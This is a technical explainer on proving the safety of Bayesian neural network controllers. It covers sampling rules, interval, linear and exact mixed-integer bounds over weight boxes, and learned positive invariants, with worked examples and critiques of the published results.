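In continuous time, Zeng and colleagues let the weights follow a locally Lipschitz function w(t) that stays inside a set W, because drawing weights independently at every instant would not give the plant a well-defined path. The action at time t is the output of the network with weights w(t), and W is a safe weight set if the system is safe for every such function. W can have any shape, and their method builds it from many small boxes.

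A proof under either definition must hold for every way the weights can vary within the set, however improbable. This includes weights that never change, so the proof also covers a controller that draws its weights from the set once and keeps them for the whole run.

Zeng and colleagues' definition excludes sudden jumps in the weights w(t), which a computer would produce if it replaced one draw with another. However, the definition sets no common limit on how fast w(t) may change, so it allows changes that are almost jumps. The barrier argument also still holds if the weights jump, because the proof uses one barrier certificate, B, for all the weights. The plant's state remains continuous, and whenever B is zero, B increases under whichever weights come next.

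### How the sampling rule changes the risk

Without a restriction on the weights, the probability of failure can depend heavily on how often the controller draws. Consider a plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) with the controller u = −wx, so that

x(t+1) = (1.5 − w) x(t)

Let w be Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Every run starts at x = 0.9, and the system is unsafe once |x| reaches 1.

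With per-run sampling, the same factor multiplies the state at every step. If w is below 0.5, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows until it passes the limit. This happens in about 2.3% of draws. (A weight above 2.5 also fails, but only about one draw in a billion is that large.)

With per-step sampling, the run fails at the first step if w is below 0.39, which has a probability of about 0.7%. If it survives, the state has usually shrunk to about half, so a later failure requires either an extreme draw or several bad ones in a row. The later steps together add less than 0.1%.

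| | One draw per run | New draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at the first step | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Fails at some point | 2.3% | about 0.8% |
| Fails if w is restricted to 0.5–1.5 | never | never |

In the last row, the factor always lies between 0 and 1, so |x| never grows, regardless of the order or frequency of the draws. The restriction keeps about 95% of draws. It is stricter than necessary, because any weight between 0.5 and 2.5 is safe, but a box centred on the mean cannot cover that whole range without including unsafe weights.

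Keeping one draw is riskier in this example because a bad weight is never replaced. Similarly, if the pendulum controller keeps draw B from the earlier table for a whole run, the rod falls, because the torque of −0.7θ − 0.25v is weaker than the roughly −1.0θ needed to hold it still. About 9% of draws from the same distribution are also too weak to hold a rod that leans to that side. A controller that redraws at every step usually corrects a weak push with a stronger one.

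An engineer can choose how often a BNN controller draws new weights, because the controller does the sampling. There is less freedom to choose when the BNN models the plant. For that case, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw new weights at each time step, which they describe as common in the literature. But if the uncertainty is about a fixed quantity, such as the mass of the rod, one draw per run seems a better description.

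### Safe one at a time, unsafe together

The scalar example might suggest that redrawing is always the safer choice. It is not. Take a closed loop with two state variables and one random weight s between 0 and 1:

x₁(t+1) = 2(1 − s) x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2s x₁(t)

Each run starts with both variables between −0.4 and 0.4, and the system is unsafe if either variable reaches 1 in absolute value. If s stays fixed, neither variable can exceed 0.8 after one step, and every two steps multiply both by 4s(1 − s), which is never more than 1. So every weight in the interval is safe if it stays fixed for the whole run.

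Now let s alternate between 0 and 1. The two resulting systems have the matrices

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Applying either matrix twice reduces any state to zero. But from the state (0, 0.4), A₁ leads to (0.8, 0) and A₂ then leads to (0, 1.6), which is unsafe. If a coin toss chose the matrix at each step, one run in four from (0, 0.4) would fail. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) uses this pair to show that individually stable systems can be unstable when combined. The product A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of 4, so each pair of steps can quadruple the state.

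The example also shows why separate safety proofs for A₁ and A₂ do not prove safety when the weights can change between steps. The states with |x₁| ≤ 0.8 and |x₂| ≤ 0.4 form a positive invariant under A₁ alone, and those with |x₁| ≤ 0.4 and |x₂| ≤ 0.8 form one under A₂ alone. Both sets contain all the initial states and no unsafe ones, so each system can be proved safe on its own. But one step of A₁ can lead to (0.8, 0), which lies outside the invariant for A₂. If the weights change then, the proof for A₂ no longer applies.

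Testing periodic switching patterns is not enough either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes a system that is stable under all such patterns but not under arbitrary switching. According to *Polynomial Norms*, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the fastest growth rate that two matrices can produce by switching is at most 1. We should therefore expect any method for safe weight sets to fail on some systems that are safe.

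What does work is a single certificate for all the weights. In discrete time, this is a positive invariant S, again with every initial state and no unsafe one, for which

f(x, π_w(x)) is in S for every x in S and every w in W

In continuous time, only the third barrier condition involves the controller, and B must satisfy it for every w in W. The same set or function still applies when the weights change, so the proof holds for any sequence of weights in W.

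In discrete time, requiring a single certificate for all weights in W excludes no safe system in principle. If every trajectory with weights from W is safe, let S be the set of all states that these trajectories visit. S contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, and every weight vector in W leads from a state in S to another state in S, so S is a common invariant. Similarly, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) notes that a linear system that is stable under arbitrary switching always has a common Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. The certificate can still be hard to find, because S may have a shape that no small network or low-degree polynomial can describe.

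### Certainty or a small probability?

Lechner and colleagues justify modifying a controller by the number of systems in use and how long they run. Both are better reasons than a streak with a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁴, which is a weak one.

They argue that a 99.9% guarantee of safety is not good enough for a car if manufacturers deploy millions of them. In a fleet of a million, a failure chance of 0.1% per car means about 1,000 failures. One reply is to demand a smaller probability, and Zeng and colleagues cite a target for autonomous driving of around 10⁻⁸ per planning horizon, the period for which the car plans ahead. Even this may be too high. If the horizon is ten seconds and a million cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet goes through 360 million horizons and fails three or four times a day. At 10⁻¹⁵, it would fail about once in 7,600 years. The size of the fleet is therefore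 a reason to require an extremely small probability of failure, but not a probability of zero.

Running time is a more serious problem. If a controller takes 20 steps per second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, whatever the state, it has a 7% chance of failing within an hour and an 82% chance within a day. A bound for a fixed number of steps cannot account for this growth in risk, and *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021) calls finite-time verification "of limited use" for systems that run indefinitely. Some failures also take many steps to appear. In the scalar example, a run with w fixed at 0.499 stays within the limit for 105 steps and crosses it at the 106th. Anisimov and colleagues mention a method, SPoRt, whose bound on the probability of violations grows with the length of the run until it is useless.

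But the risk does not always accumulate this way. With per-step sampling, the scalar system has about a 0.8% chance of ever failing, because its state shrinks towards zero and failure becomes less and less likely. For some systems, then, it makes sense to bound the probability of failure over an unlimited run.

The main advantage of using a probability of safety is that one can estimate it for systems far too complicated for a proof. Michelmore and colleagues define a controller as safe to a level δ if it keeps the car within a safe set for a given number of steps with probability at least δ. They note that engineers widely use similar measures to certify systems that combine software and physical parts. Their controller steers from camera images in a driving simulator. The methods for safe weight sets can't be applied to it because they need equations for the plant, and nobody has usable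 equations for how a street scene will look to a camera.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes simulation-based methods as more flexible and scalable than formal ones, but with conclusions that depend strongly on how well the samples cover real operating conditions. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), testing alone also cannot rule out rare failures or failures that build up from small errors over a long run.

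Sure safety is also not always worth enforcing. Seven wrong-way draws in a row are a far smaller danger to the pendulum than a motor that burns out once in a billion hours. Excluding draws that will never occur in practice does not make the pendulum noticeably safer, and it may remove useful behaviour. But with one draw per run, the pendulum's weak draws cause failures often enough that excluding them is clearly worthwhile.

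Another objection to probabilities is that the posterior is usually approximate. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, by Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, found that common approximations, including variational inference, do not update consistently as data arrive and lose information about earlier data. This is a good reason to distrust a tiny probability if the BNN models the plant, because the real plant does not draw its behaviour from the approximation. Wicker and colleagues accordingly state that their results hold only for the particular posterior used. The objection is weaker for a BNN controller, which does draw its weights from the approximate posterior. That distribution therefore gives the correct probability of each draw, even if it summarises the data poorly. An error in the plant model can still make the calculated risk wrong, but it can also invalidate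 a proof of sure safety.

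## How can a whole set of networks be checked at once?

A certificate for a weight box has to hold for all of the infinitely many networks in the box. The verifier therefore has to determine which actions the network can output when the state can be anywhere in a box T and the weights anywhere in a box W. This narrower problem involves neither the plant nor time.

Tools for ordinary networks rely on fixed weights, which make the expression Wx + b in each layer linear in x, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. These tools do not apply directly when the weights are uncertain, because each layer then multiplies two unknowns, W and x.

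### Interval bounds

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extends interval arithmetic to a set of networks. At each layer, the method has an interval for every weight w and every activation z, the output of a unit in the previous layer. The product wz is linear in w when z is fixed and linear in z when w is fixed, so its smallest and largest values occur at corners of the rectangle of possible (w, z) pairs.

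For each connection, the tool multiplies each end of the weight's interval by each end of the input's interval and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. It sums the smallest products and the largest products separately over all incoming connections, then adds the interval for the offset. Since the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends gives the interval for the next layer.

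Suppose the two uncertain weights in the two-unit pendulum network are each within one standard deviation of their means. The weight from θ to h₁ then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the weight from h₁ to u lies between −1.3 and −0.7. If the rod is at rest at some θ between 0.2 and 0.3, h₁ lies between 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Multiplying each end of h₁'s range by each end of the second weight's range gives −0.39, −0.21, −0.975 and −0.525, so the action u lies between −0.975 and −0.21.

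Both limits are exact, but they do not show whether every network in the box pushes the rod back, because the interval does not record which action belongs to which angle. An action of −0.21 would be too weak to hold the rod at θ = 0.3, but a network in the box outputs −0.21 only at θ = 0.2, where it is just strong enough.

In other cases the limits themselves are far too wide. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

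h₁ = max(0, w₁x)

h₂ = max(0, w₂x)

The output is h₁ − h₂, and both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic puts each hidden unit between 0 and 1.1, and so the output between −1.1 and 1.1. These bounds are too wide, because an output of 1.1 would require x to be 1 in one unit and 0 in the other. Since x is never negative, the output equals (w₁ − w₂)x. The weights differ by at most 0.2, so the true range is −0.2 to 0.2.

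### Linear bounds

The second method of Wicker and colleagues keeps track of the input by bounding each product with linear functions instead of numbers. Write w_L and w_U for the ends of the weight's interval, and z_L for the lower end of the activation's. Neither w − w_L nor z − z_L can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound:

wz ≥ w_L z + z_L w − w_L z_L

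In the same way, (w_U − w)(z − z_L) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

wz ≤ w_U z + z_L w − w_U z_L

These are two of McCormick's inequalities, a standard tool in optimisation. The method also bounds each ReLU between two lines, as it would for an ordinary network, and carries the linear functions through the layers. The final bounds are linear in the state and in all the weights, so their extremes over the two boxes are easy to compute.

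In the example with two hidden units, the lower end of x's range is zero, so the inequalities reduce to 0.9x ≤ h ≤ 1.1x for both units. The output is therefore between −0.2x and 0.2x, which is its true range. For the pendulum, the linear bounds give u ≤ −1.05θ. The torque needed to hold the rod still is about −1.0θ, so every network in the box moves a resting rod in this range of angles back towards upright.

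Linear bounds are not always exact. If x can be negative, they lose some accuracy even without any ReLUs:

| | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | −1.1 to 1.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| x from −1 to 1, ReLUs removed | −2.2 to 2.2 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

McCormick's full set has two lower and two upper bounds for each product. Using all four would give the true range in the second row, but the tool would have to keep track of several bounding functions for each unit instead of one lower and one upper.

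Linear bounds also take longer to compute, because their running time grows with the square of the number of layers, while that of interval bounds grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

### An exact encoding

Small networks can be checked without approximation. Lechner and colleagues write the problem as a set of constraints that has a solution exactly when some network in the box maps some allowed input to an unsafe output. If a solver proves that there is no solution, every network in the box is safe.

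The obvious way to do this would make every weight a variable. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the constraints would then contain products of variables, which standard mixed-integer linear solvers cannot handle directly. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by leaving the weights out. Take a neuron whose incoming activations are z₁, z₂, and so on. Its weights have means μ₁, μ₂, and so on, its offset has mean m, and each may differ from its mean by up to ε. Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so the neuron's input a is smallest when every weight is at its lower end and largest when every weight is at its upper end:

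Σ (μⱼ − ε) zⱼ + (m − ε) ≤ a ≤ Σ (μⱼ + ε) zⱼ + (m + ε)

The means and ε are known numbers, so both sides are linear in the activations. Interval arithmetic uses the same endpoints, but here the activations remain variables, so the solver accounts for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x.

In the first layer, the inputs are state variables such as the angle, which may be negative. If x = −2 and the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the smallest product is −2.2 and comes from the larger weight. The encoding therefore splits each input into a positive part p = max(0, x) and a negative part q = min(0, x), and pairs each part with the appropriate end:

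Σ [(μⱼ − ε) pⱼ + (μⱼ + ε) qⱼ] + (m − ε) ≤ a

a ≤ Σ [(μⱼ + ε) pⱼ + (μⱼ − ε) qⱼ] + (m + ε)

(The main text of the paper has a misprint in the upper bound, which its appendix corrects.)

The ReLUs remain. If a neuron's input lies between l < 0 and r > 0, a variable d that must be 0 or 1 can record whether the neuron is on. Four linear constraints then force h = max(0, a):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ r·d, h ≤ a − l(1 − d)

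The constraints give h = a when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. Interval arithmetic can supply suitable values of l and r.

### Why the encoding is exact

If a network in the box maps an allowed input to an unsafe output, the values of its neurons satisfy all the constraints.

For the other direction, suppose that the solver returns a solution. It contains a value for every neuron but no weights, so the proof has to construct weights that produce these values. Consider a neuron whose input in the solution is a, with lower and upper limits A and B. If none of its incoming activations is negative, move all of its weights and its offset together from the lower ends of their ranges to the upper ends. At a fraction s of the way, the neuron's input is A + s(B − A), which equals a when s = (a − A)/(B − A). (If A and B are equal, any s works.) If an incoming activation is negative, its weight moves from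 its upper end to its lower end instead.

Every other neuron has its own row of weights, so its value of s can differ without affecting the first neuron. Repeating this for all neurons in all layers gives a single weight vector inside the box. The network with those weights produces the unsafe output, so the constraints allow no false alarms.

In their proof, Lechner and colleagues treat a whole layer at once, arguing that a continuous function of the weights takes every value between any two of its values. This is true if the function outputs a single number, but not in general if it outputs several. Their theorem still holds, but the argument has to be made for each neuron separately.

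In the example with two hidden units, the constraints reduce to 0.9x ≤ h₁ ≤ 1.1x and 0.9x ≤ h₂ ≤ 1.1x. If outputs of 0.21 or more are unsafe, no solution exists. If the unsafe threshold is 0.15 instead, one solution is x = 1, h₁ = 1.05 and h₂ = 0.9, and the construction gives the weights 1.05 and 0.9.

The proof requires each weight to appear only once. In a convolutional network, many neurons share the same weights, so s cannot be set independently for each neuron. The same problem arises if the constraints cover two time steps and the controller keeps one draw of the weights for the whole run, because the encoding would let the weights change between steps. The encoding would still be sound, but it could raise false alarms. The method of Lechner and colleagues checks an invariant, which involves only one step, so the time-step problem does not affect it.

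### Which solvers apply

Lechner and colleagues name three kinds of solver:

- **Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP)** handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The allowed inputs and unsafe outputs must have linear descriptions, and every neuron needs finite limits, so both the input set and ε must be bounded.
- **Reluplex** extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs directly. It does not need finite limits but is generally slower than MILP.
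- **Nonlinear SMT solvers**, such as dReal, also accept curved sets. They can replace the 0-or-1 variable with a real number d that satisfies d(d − 1) = 0. They too are slower than MILP.

Uncertain weights add little to the size of the problem. A network with 16 hidden units needs at most 16 on-off variables if its weights are fixed, and uncertain weights add one more for each input whose sign can vary. The worst-case solving time still grows exponentially, as it does for a single network, so Batten and colleagues describe the method as suitable only for small networks.

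### Covering a posterior with boxes

Interval and linear bounds are the practical choice for larger networks. Wicker and colleagues used them in 2020 to bound what they call probabilistic safety, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in T into a set S of acceptable outputs.

The algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it, with sides proportional to each weight's spread. It then bounds the outputs of all networks in the box and keeps the box only if all the outputs are acceptable. After many draws, it merges overlapping boxes and adds up their posterior mass. Every network in these boxes is safe, so the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe. Wider boxes cover more of the posterior but are more likely to fail the check.

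If every network in each of several boxes gives acceptable actions throughout T, a controller can switch between the boxes at every step and its actions remain acceptable. However, switching between controllers that are each safe in closed loop can be unsafe, as in the example with matrices A₁ and A₂. Fixing an acceptable range of actions first, and then looking for weights that keep the network's actions within it, avoids this problem.

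Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a BNN with 512 hidden units that advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They checked four properties, using between 2,000 and 10,500 draws for each:

| Property, for all inputs in a chosen region | Interval bounds | Time | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is a fast descent | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
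| The advice is a fast climb | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| The advice is never a fast descent | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| The advice is never a fast climb | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

Linear bounds took about five times as long and improved the results slightly. The properties concern only the network, so none of these figures is a probability of avoiding a collision.

They also applied interval bounds to MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they proved for more than half of 100 images that at least 90% of the posterior probability is on networks that classify the image correctly, or at least consistently, under small changes. With two layers of 512 units, or about 670,000 weights, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. But each pixel could change by only 0.001, about a quarter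 of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Verification also gets harder as the posterior over the weights gets wider. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 method as practical only for small networks or posteriors with little variance.

### Bounds from above

A low lower bound may mean that the BNN is unsafe or that the bounds are loose. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore added an upper bound. A whole weight box is unsafe if there is a single input for which every network in the box gives an unacceptable output.

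The algorithm draws a weight vector and uses a standard gradient-based attack to find an input that produces an unacceptable output with those weights. It then bounds the outputs at that input for all weights in a box around the vector. If all these outputs are unacceptable, the box counts as unsafe. One minus the total probability mass of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound on the probability of safety.

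They applied both bounds to 40 BNNs that advise an aircraft to turn left or right, each with 125 hidden units. They divided the possible inputs into 1.8 million regions and called a region safe if the probability of correct advice throughout it was above 0.98, and unsafe if it was below 0.05. About 74% of the regions were safe, 20% unsafe and 6% undecided. The computation took 61 hours, run in parallel. The networks' ordinary accuracy was 92%, so many correct answers did not have a robustness certificate. Regions that call for a strong turn had the lowest certified share, at just over half.

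However, these figures do not fit the settings given in the paper. The analysis used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a drawn weight vector. Such a box contains at most 98.8% of the distribution of any one weight. For 1,000 independent weights, it contains less than four millionths of the joint distribution, and each of these networks has more weights than that. Five such boxes therefore cannot contain 98% of the posterior. Either the boxes were much wider, or the calculation differed from the published formula. The method is sound in principle, but the percentages need checking before anyone relies on them.

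### Choosing better boxes

A fixed box size suits some inputs and not others, so Batten and colleagues let each box grow. Their simpler algorithm starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and extends it by the same number of standard deviations each time the check succeeds. It keeps the last box that passed. A second algorithm uses the gradient of the output to find which weight changes are harmless, and extends the box further in those directions.

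One of their examples shows why this helps. The network is max(0, w₂ · max(0, w₁x)) with x = 1, both weights have a standard Gaussian distribution, and outputs up to 1 are safe. An unsafe output requires both weights to be positive with a product above 1, so about 95% of weight draws are safe. The largest safe square centred on the means, with both weights between −1 and 1, contains only 47% of the distribution. Lowering either weight keeps the output safe, so the square can be extended downwards without limit. The only requirement is then that each weight is at most 1, which raises the share to 71%. Additional boxes can cover some of the remaining safe weights.

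On MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Batten and colleagues obtained bounds up to 40% tighter than those of the earlier sampling method. Their method requires an additional check for each enlargement. They used the linear bounds of Wicker and colleagues, but their algorithms work with any method of bounding the outputs.

Weight boxes are also useful when the weights are uncertain for other reasons. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) ask how much worse an ordinary network may perform on new data than on its training data. They compute a box that contains every weight vector that training could have produced with up to k of the training examples replaced. Interval arithmetic then bounds the error of every network in the box on a given example. If replacing a few examples can change the error only slightly, the network cannot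 have depended too heavily on any of them.

They applied this to small image classifiers and to final layers trained on top of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, but loosened as they added layers. Wicker and colleagues had found the same loosening for BNNs in 2023. Adding layers with uncertain weights compounds the error, so the method best suits controllers with one or two small hidden layers.

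### Bounds on averages and samples

Sure safety requires bounds that hold for every network in a box. Some methods for BNNs instead bound the average output, which can hide dangerous individual networks. In the example with two hidden units, if w₁ and w₂ have the same distribution, the average output is zero for every x, but the outputs of individual networks range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Wicker and colleagues (2023) give such a bound, which they call decision robustness. It multiplies the worst output in each weight box by the box's posterior mass, does the same with the worst possible output for the posterior mass outside all boxes, and adds the results. Suppose boxes with 90% of the mass give torques between −0.6 and −0.4, and the motor limits all other torques to between −1 and 1. The average torque then lies between −0.64 and −0.26. Without the motor's limits, the remaining 10% could make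 the average arbitrarily large.

Wicker and colleagues used this bound on photographs of two kinds of traffic sign. With ordinary training, the BNN classified 98% of test images correctly, but they could not certify any image they tried. Training for robustness allowed them to certify 53.8% of 250 images, but accuracy fell to 72%. (The boxes extended three standard deviations, so the doubt about the settings applies here too.)

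BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, bounds the average output without dividing up the weight space. It starts at the last layer and writes the average output as a function of the activations entering that layer. It then averages this function over the weights of the layer before, and continues back to the input. It can work one layer at a time because weights in different layers are independent. The exact functions are too complicated to compute, so the method encloses each one between piecewise linear functions. These need several pieces because Gaussian weights can make the activations arbitrarily large, and a single line would fit poorly over an unlimited range.

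On Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothing, BNN-DP improved the guaranteed lower bound by an average of 93% over an earlier method and ran about 1,000 times faster. It bounds the network's average output, so its bounds would apply to a controller that always uses the exact mean action, but not to one that uses the action from a single draw of the network's weights.

Cardelli and colleagues instead use sampling to estimate the proportion of networks that are robust, with an error and a confidence level chosen in advance. They draw networks from the posterior and analyse each one with tools for ordinary networks. Each check may be a proof, but only for the network drawn. If 1,000 sampled networks all pass, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the posterior fails, but some networks may still fail.

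*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. This measure is much more sensitive to bad draws than an ordinary average. But it is still an average, and the method estimates it from sampled weights, so the method cannot rule out a single dangerous network.

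## How can a discrete-time system be proved safe for all time?

Bounding the outputs of every network in a weight box covers only a single decision. To cover a whole run, Lechner and colleagues combine the box with a positive invariant, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. They train a second neural network to describe this set, then use a solver to prove that the set is invariant for every weight vector in the box.

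### One invariant for the whole box

Let W be the weight box of radius ε around the posterior means. A set of states S is a safe positive invariant for W if it meets three conditions:

1. S contains every initial state.
2. S contains no unsafe state.
3. For every state x in S and every weight vector w in W, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) is in S.

Such a set guarantees safety by induction. Take any trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), … in which the controller uses weight vectors w₀, w₁, w₂, … from the box. The first state is in S by condition 1. If x(t) is in S, then x(t+1) is also in S by condition 3 with w = w_t. Every state of the trajectory is therefore in S, and by condition 2 none is unsafe.

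In the scalar system from earlier, x(t+1) = (1.5 − w) x(t), runs start at x = 0.9, and |x| never grows if w stays within 0.5 of its mean of 1. The states with |x| ≤ 0.95 therefore form a safe positive invariant for ε = 0.5. A network with two hidden units can describe this set:

g(x) = 0.95 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The set consists of the states where g(x) ≥ 0.

### Learning the set

The right shape for the candidate set is much harder to guess for a pendulum, so Lechner and colleagues train a neural network g to define it. A state x is in the set if g(x) ≥ 0. The network has one hidden layer of 12 units (32 for the collision avoidance task), and its weights are fixed numbers, unlike the controller's.

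The training data consist of a list of labelled states and a list of counterexamples. The first list starts with random samples from the initial set, labelled 1, and from the unsafe set, labelled 0. Each counterexample is a pair of states (x, x′) such that some network in the box moves the plant from x to x′ in one step, although an earlier version of g placed x inside the set and x′ outside it.

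Training minimises the loss

L(g) = average of ℓ(g(x), y) over the labelled states + λ · average of c(g(x), g(x′)) over the counterexamples

where y is the label and λ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The function ℓ is a classification loss, such as the logistic loss:

ℓ(z, 1) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ℓ(z, 0) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The first term therefore penalises initial states with a low g and unsafe states with a high one. The second term penalises steps that lead out of the set:

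c(z, z′) = ℓ(z, 0) · ℓ(z′, 1) if z > 0 and z′ < 0, and otherwise 0

Suppose g(x) = 0.5 and g(x′) = −0.2. The penalty is 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.78, and it disappears once either value changes sign. Training can achieve this by pushing x out of the set or bringing x′ in, and the slope of the loss leads training to do some of both.

The labelled states help to determine which of the two happens. The earlier pendulum, falling outward at θ = 0.89, becomes unsafe one step later whatever the motor does. The labels keep that unsafe state outside the candidate invariant, so training has to exclude the state before it too. States that lead to this newly excluded state may then turn up as counterexamples, and the excluded region grows backwards from the unsafe set. The included region likewise grows forwards from the initial states. If the two regions must overlap, some trajectory leads from an initial state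 to an unsafe one and no invariant exists.

At the start, the labels cover only the initial and unsafe states. For the pendulum, the initial states make up only about 6% of the states outside the unsafe set. An optional step, which Lechner and colleagues call bootstrapping, simulates runs of limited length from random states and labels each starting state by whether its run reached an unsafe state. Some of these labels are wrong, because a run may stop too early or happen to sample weights that avoid the unsafe states. Wrong labels can make the search harder but cannot produce a false proof, because the solver does not use the labels.

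Lechner and colleagues also prove that if the loss counts each misclassified state as exactly 1, every safe positive invariant has a loss of zero. The theorem is of limited practical use. Its proof assumes that all labelled states come from the initial or unsafe set, so it does not cover bootstrapping. This loss also has no useful gradient for training, and the logistic loss is never exactly zero.

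### Checking the candidate

After each round of training, the solver tests the three conditions. It begins with the third, for which it searches for states x and x′ and an action u such that:

- g(x) ≥ 0
- some network in the box outputs u in state x
- x′ = f(x, u)
- g(x′) < 0

The exact mixed-integer encoding of the weight box handles the second requirement. If the plant is piecewise linear, the whole search is a single mixed-integer linear program. For the pendulum, this program has 40 ReLUs, 16 in the controller and 12 in each of the two copies of g. They have up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) on-off patterns, and the input signs and motor limits add more.

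The solver maximises g(x) − g(x′) to find the worst violation. If it finds one, it adds the pair (x, x′) to the counterexamples and training resumes. Because the encoding is exact, every such pair is a step the controller could take. If it finds no violation, the solver searches for an initial state with g(x) < 0 and then for an unsafe state with g(x) ≥ 0, and adds any it finds to the labelled states. Once all three searches find nothing, the candidate is a safe positive invariant.

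Mixed-integer solvers generally do not accept strict inequalities such as g(x′) < 0. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations*, Lechner (2022) suggests searching for g(x′) ≤ −δ instead, where δ is a small positive number. However, the solver would then miss steps to states where g lies between −δ and 0, which are also outside the set. Searching for g(x′) ≤ 0 would catch these steps, and the only valid candidates it would reject are those with a step that ends exactly where g is zero.

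### Enlarging the box

A proof for a larger box preserves more of the trained controller, so Lechner and colleagues increase ε in stages. The schedule in Lechner's thesis starts at 0, which means verifying only the mean network, and continues with 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and so on. They report the results in multiples of the weights' standard deviation.

Each stage starts from the network g and the labelled states of the last successful stage. This saves time because any invariant for the larger box is also an invariant for the smaller one, so the previous g may need only small changes. The search ends when a stage runs out of time.

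In the scalar example, w has a standard deviation of 0.25. At two standard deviations, the box is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, for which an invariant exists. At three, the box includes w = 0.25, which takes the state from 0.9 to 1.125 in one step. The search would therefore return two standard deviations, which here is the exact limit. In general, the true limit may lie between two stages, or well beyond the last success if the next stage failed only because it was too slow.

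After the proof, the controller must draw its weights from inside the box. Redrawing every weight whenever one falls outside becomes exponentially slower as the number of weights grows. Lechner's thesis points out that if the weights are independent, the controller can redraw only those that fell outside and get the same distribution.

### The experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three problems. Two are the linear system and the pendulum described earlier. In the third, collision avoidance, an intruder starts five steps away and comes one step closer each time. Its sideways position and that of the agent are whole numbers between −2 and 2 at the start, and the agent can move by −1, 0 or 1 per step. They collide if their positions differ by at most 1 when the intruder arrives. (The paper gives the distance at which a collision occurs as 5, the same as at the start. This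 would make some initial states unsafe, so it is presumably a misprint for 0.)

They chose this problem because, unlike a balanced pendulum, the system does not settle into the same states in every run. However, it is a weak test of safety over unlimited time because the intruder never returns. Five moves therefore decide every run, and the agent can face at most 225 different states while making them, few enough to check one at a time.

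For each problem, one BNN has random weights in all layers and another only from the second layer on. The second kind is easier to verify. Its hidden units are fixed functions of the state, and for the pendulum it has 17 random weights and offsets instead of 65. The table gives the largest verified radius in standard deviations, with the running time in brackets:

| Problem | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining on counterexamples | Retraining and bootstrapping |
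|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | From second layer | failed (3 s) | 1.5 (569 s) | 2 (760 s) |
| Linear system | All layers | 0.2 (3 s) | 0.5 (6 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
| Pendulum | From second layer | failed (2 s) | 2 (220 s) | 2 (40 s) |
| Pendulum | All layers | failed (2 s) | 0.2 (1,729 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | From second layer | failed (2 s) | failed | 2 (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | failed (2 s) | failed | 1.5 (225 s) |

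The method depends on retraining on counterexamples. Without it, the first candidate failed in five of the six cases, and in the sixth it held only for a very small box. Retraining can take only a few rounds. *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems* (Lechner, 2022), a talk on this work, shows a learned invariant after one round and after five.

Collision avoidance needed bootstrapping as well as retraining, probably because the initial and unsafe states are five steps apart, with no labels in between. Bootstrapping also raised the verified radius for the all-layer pendulum from 0.2 to 1.5 and halved the time. For the all-layer linear system, it took 16 times as long, with no improvement. Lechner and colleagues report only one setting without retraining, so the effect of bootstrapping alone is unclear. They also report no repeated runs, so the smaller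 differences may be due to chance.

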